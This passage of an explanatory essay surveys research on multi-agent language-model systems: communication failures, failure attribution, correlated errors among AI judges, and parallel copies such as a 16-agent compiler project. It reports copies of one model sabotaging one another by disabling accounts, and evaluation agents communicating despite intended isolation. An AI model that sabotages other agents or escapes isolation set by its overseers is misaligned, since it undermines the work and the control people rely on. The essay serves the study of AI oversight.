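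Dividing a task at a bridge edge also helps an overseer, because everything one part needs from another passes through a single place where someone can read it. But the diagram shows only what each step depends on, not whether a message means what a person would take it to mean or whether two parts are likely to make the same mistake.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

The most recent evidence on how agents communicate comes from teams that discuss a question together instead of dividing it. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 discussions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics. They analysed 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, and compared these with 500 successful discussions.

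| Problem | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |

Mistakes were common in both failed and successful discussions, and 91% of the successful discussions contained at least one. The discussions differed mostly in whether the agents corrected their mistakes. This is partly true by definition, because a group that ends with the wrong answer has failed to correct something. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative because they don't follow from the definitions.

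Many of the failures began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. From then on, agents made fewer reasoning errors but agreed prematurely more often. When most agents started out wrong, the group ended up right about a third of the time.

Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and minorities with the correct answer lost the argument more often. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. New outside evidence seems to have helped more than additional agents did.

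### Tracing a failure to one agent

When a pipeline fails, an overseer wants to know which part to fix. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors jointly caused the failure and no single correction would fix it, *DCFA* picks the error whose correction would help the most.

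Even this careful definition can be hard to apply. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to find some information, after which another agent makes it up. They regard the fabrication as the decisive error, because a later agent could have noticed and filled a gap but would have trouble detecting made-up information. Yet a successful search would also have prevented the failure, and the search came earlier, so under the definition the failed search seems to be the decisive error.

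Automated methods do poorly at finding the decisive step. Wang and colleagues cite results from Who&When, a benchmark for this problem, in which the best methods found the step about 15% of the time in traces of 10 steps, compared with 10% for random guessing, and almost never in traces of nearly 100 steps. Wang and colleagues' own method improved on earlier ones by up to 8.27%.

Part of the method uses a simulation to estimate what would have happened if the agents had got the first i steps right. To do this, it joins corrected versions of those steps to the rest of the original trace. But real agents would have acted differently after the corrected steps, so the rest of the trace may no longer make sense. The method also uses the correct answer to the task, which an overseer often doesn't have.

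Using several judges doesn't settle what caused a failure. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models disagreed about the detailed causes of failures even when they had the same inputs and definitions. Failed runs also often finished without an error message, so an overseer may not know there is a failure to trace. Both problems are reasons to check each stage as it finishes, while the trace is short and before the next agent builds on any mistake.

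### Wrong from the start or broken by a change

The studies by Cemri, Kim and Yuan and their colleagues show that a team can lose information or divide a task in the wrong place on its first run. The missing link in the Doom task, for example, was a fault in the original plan. None of these studies measured a team before and after a change.

Pitre and colleagues did observe agents change, abandoning correct answers after reading other agents' messages. This is adaptation in context, but it happens within a single discussion and would also happen on the first day. The agents all worked on the same question, so this also isn't evidence about a division of labour that once worked.

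Kim and colleagues' comparison between models comes closer. If extra agents tend to help weaker models and hinder stronger ones, a team that was useful last year may do worse than a single agent after its models are upgraded. But they compared different models side by side and measured performance, so they didn't test whether checks on the separate parts would miss more errors after an upgrade.

The disparity model belongs with the divisions that broke later, because the detectors had done better before the replacement. A system in *MedForge-RSI* (2026) belongs there too. It detects fake medical images and improves itself by revising its own written directive. After its tenth round of revision, it adopted seven changes together, each safe alone. The balance of its errors then reversed. It recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fake ones, and ten more rounds of revision didn't restore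 the earlier balance.

Only one combination of those seven changes was about to go into use, and a single test of it would probably have exposed the problem. Testing the changes one at a time takes seven tests, and testing every possible combination takes 127.

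## Many copies of one model working in parallel

The stages of a pipeline do different jobs, but developers also run many copies of one model side by side. The hospital could split its 400 studies among 16 copies of the analyst, or have three copies read the same study and take the majority answer. Either approach helps only if the copies differ, in what they do when the work is split or in the mistakes they make when they vote. Because the copies have identical weights, any difference has to come from their instructions, the material they read or the randomness in how they pick words.

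### The same choice, many times over

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what groups of Claude agents did with little supervision. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a shared computer game at the same time. Each had to name its branch (the separate line of code it would work on), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told each member of a group to create something impressive, over half built a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

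Duplicate names do little harm, but the same tendency causes problems when agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Testing one agent alone might have raised no concern, because a single program making requests that often may do no damage.

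These are striking examples rather than measured rates, and Anthropic did not run the same experiments on people. Anthropic expects agents with different histories and underlying models to vary more, but still less than people would in the same situation.

Copies can also work against one another, because they share interests only if their instructions are compatible. In the debate about factored cognition, Wei Dai had suggested that identical, well-meaning copies would avoid the conflicting interests that make organisations inefficient. Anthropic later told three copies of one model each to convert the same program into a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts. In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the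 agents eventually agreed a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

### Avoiding conflicts by hardly sharing files

Anthropic ran the game project with five Claude models, in groups of 10 to 80 agents that worked for 12 hours. When an agent finished a change, it opened a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. Anthropic measured how many pull requests were merged and how much code the agents shared.

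An agent's code sharing is the proportion of its files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files where it wrote more itself. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another. Its score is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A score of 0 means that nobody else touched its files.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because the typical agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Assigning roles in advance or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

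Agents that keep to their own files are easier to check individually. But a high merge rate isn't evidence that they can coordinate when a task requires them to share files. Every group also produced a bad game, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had similar trouble with agents of equal rank. The agents coordinated through a shared file, which each agent had to lock before updating. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then removed the locks, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes instead. In the company's next design, some agents made plans and others carried them out.

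### Facts that only one member knows

Dividing the reading among copies creates another difficulty, which Anthropic tested with *hidden profile* tasks. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, but some agents know facts that nobody else has, and these show that the other option is right.

A single agent with all the facts chose the right option almost every time. Across 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

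Groups of people make the same mistake, so identical weights may not be the cause. Anthropic did not report a comparison with groups of different models. The result still matters whenever a task is divided so that each agent reads only part of the evidence, because the group could reach the wrong conclusion even if a check on each agent's reading found nothing wrong. Collecting all the facts in one place before anyone decides seems safer, given how well the single agent did.

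Telling agents to trust one another more isn't a good remedy. Anthropic also had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that believed every claim, even when only one source made it, would do better in the discussions but worse at choosing routes.

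### A search where copies worked well

Copies did much better at searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Anthropic compared two ways of organising Mythos Preview agents. In one, each agent searched an assigned part of the code alone. In the other, 45 agents with identical instructions shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

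| | Separate agents | Coordinating group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents. Counting only the flaws in those directories, the group found roughly 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to search elsewhere.

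The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so Anthropic calls the searches largely complementary, though those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found. The group missed the other nine.

This task suits parallel copies because no agent depends on another's work. If one misses a flaw, the other findings are still valid. The copies also became less alike as they worked, because they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. In this case, adaptation in context improved the division of labour.

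### Measuring how alike models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues also measured shared mistakes on a larger leaderboard of 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers accounted for such similarities.

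This distorts the marks that one model gives another. A judge that would have made the same mistake accepts a wrong answer, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrates better models, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so CAPA subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

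κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random using the probabilities it gives to the options. To find c_exp, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. With four options per question,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3

If both averages are 0.8, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.013 ≈ 0.65. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

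Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. All nine judges they tested also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was between 0.35 and 0.65 after accounting for the accuracy of the model being judged. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41%). These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

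Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses is better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

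n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three judges from three companies therefore gave less information than two independent ones. By the same formula, the panel of nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, while human annotators on the same items were equivalent to 5.8. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors less alike. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because an independent judge adds little if it is often wrong. The three judges from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%.

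### Why a different model may not help much

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a checker from another model family may achieve little. Suppose that two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

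If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both accept about 9.8% of false claims (0.04 + 0.058). Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than a less correlated one.

The correlations in this example are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs within a family and across families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer false claims together than pairs within a family with one type of probe (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), but slightly more with another (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

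Their paper also gives a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases in which both models accept only the false claim. Depending on the data, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

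### Copies as second opinions

Most of these comparisons involve different models. Copies of one model generally do worse. Hossain and colleagues trained one small model twice with different random seeds. The errors of the two resulting judges had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different small models, and adding the second version increased n_eff by only 0.11. But the correlation between the leading models from three companies was higher, at 0.56, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either.

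Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared groups of programs by one model with mixed groups, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured how much of that improvement it delivered:

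effectiveness = actual gain / gain expected with independent failures

The figure was 27% for groups of three programs from a single model and 24% for groups of five. Mixed groups reached 44% at both sizes. Majority votes at the leaves of a tree of subquestions would likewise lose much of their value if the voters were copies of one model.

Even so, groups of five programs from a single model solved more problems than mixed groups (94% compared with 91%), perhaps because stronger models supplied more of the programs in the single-model groups. Changing the instructions made almost no difference to how independently the programs failed, which suggests that telling copies to be creative won't make them much more independent.

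The task can also make different programs fail together. Many of the agent-written missile programs that Ron and colleagues tested wrongly used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same coding system, such as Claude Code, and 55% of pairs from different systems.

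Asking one model the same question repeatedly has similar limits. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer models would get more of these questions right, but repetition still can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time.

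A copy can still be a useful reviewer if it catches errors the original made by chance or because of something in its context. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52.2%. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs, then had a model review its own work. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines how many errors the model found with how many of its reports were right. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse, but a second review in that session scored 21.7%. The evidence therefore favours a fresh session mainly over reviewing twice in the original one.

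Running agents in separate sessions doesn't guarantee that they stay isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI evaluation agents were communicating with one another even though they were meant to be isolated.

### A compiler built by 16 copies

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a project in which an effective way of dividing the work stopped being effective because the agents made good progress. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run, and this one had to compile Linux. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

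Agents chose their own tasks, without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that synchronised their files made the later one choose again. After finishing the work, an agent merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the text file.

At first, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failure to fix. For quick checks, Carlini gave each agent its own random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample throughout, so it could tell when it had broken something. Because the samples differed, the agents together covered far more of the tests than any one of them did.

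Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, few separate failures were left to divide among the agents. Each agent then worked on getting a different small program to compile, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua, which again gave them separate problems.

The agents then moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. The job had no bridge edge at which to divide it, and because there was only one task, a rule against claiming the same task didn't help.

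The original division of work made sense while the agents had separate failures to fix, but it broke down when they ran out of them, even though the model hadn't changed. The breakdown wasted effort, but it was easy to notice because the agents kept undoing one another's work, and it didn't hide a fault from Carlini.

UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides that discusses the project, gives a simple test for whether two tasks can run in parallel. Tasks A and B are independent if neither changes a file that the other reads or changes:

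writes(A) ∩ (reads(B) ∪ writes(B)) = ∅, and the same with A and B swapped

Sixteen agents rewriting the same part of a compiler clearly fail this test. But according to the slides, tasks that involve different files can also interfere through a shared requirement.

Carlini found a new way to divide the work using GCC, an established compiler that could already compile Linux:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
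2. If the kernel works, the fault isn't in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If it doesn't, recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, until only the files that cause the failure are left.

Different agents now had different files to investigate, and so different bugs to fix. Their fixes all went into the same compiler and often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux for three types of processor, although it relied on GCC for one small part of the start-up code on one of them.

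GCC also gave the agents a check that, unlike another copy of Claude, was unlikely to share Claude's mistakes.

Other dependencies remained. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to stop agents from merging such changes. This helped, but when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations, new features and fixes still often broke things that had worked.

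Some pairs of kernel files also worked when Claude's compiler compiled either one alone but failed when it compiled both. For example, each file might use slightly more memory than it should, and only the two together exceed the limit. Such faults are much harder to find than a single bad file. Among 1,000 files, repeatedly halving the suspects finds one bad file in about ten tests, but there are 499,500 pairs. Carlini used *delta debugging*, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing case to find a small combination that still fails. Delta debugging has to start from a larger set that fails, so someone still had to test the files together after each had passed alone.
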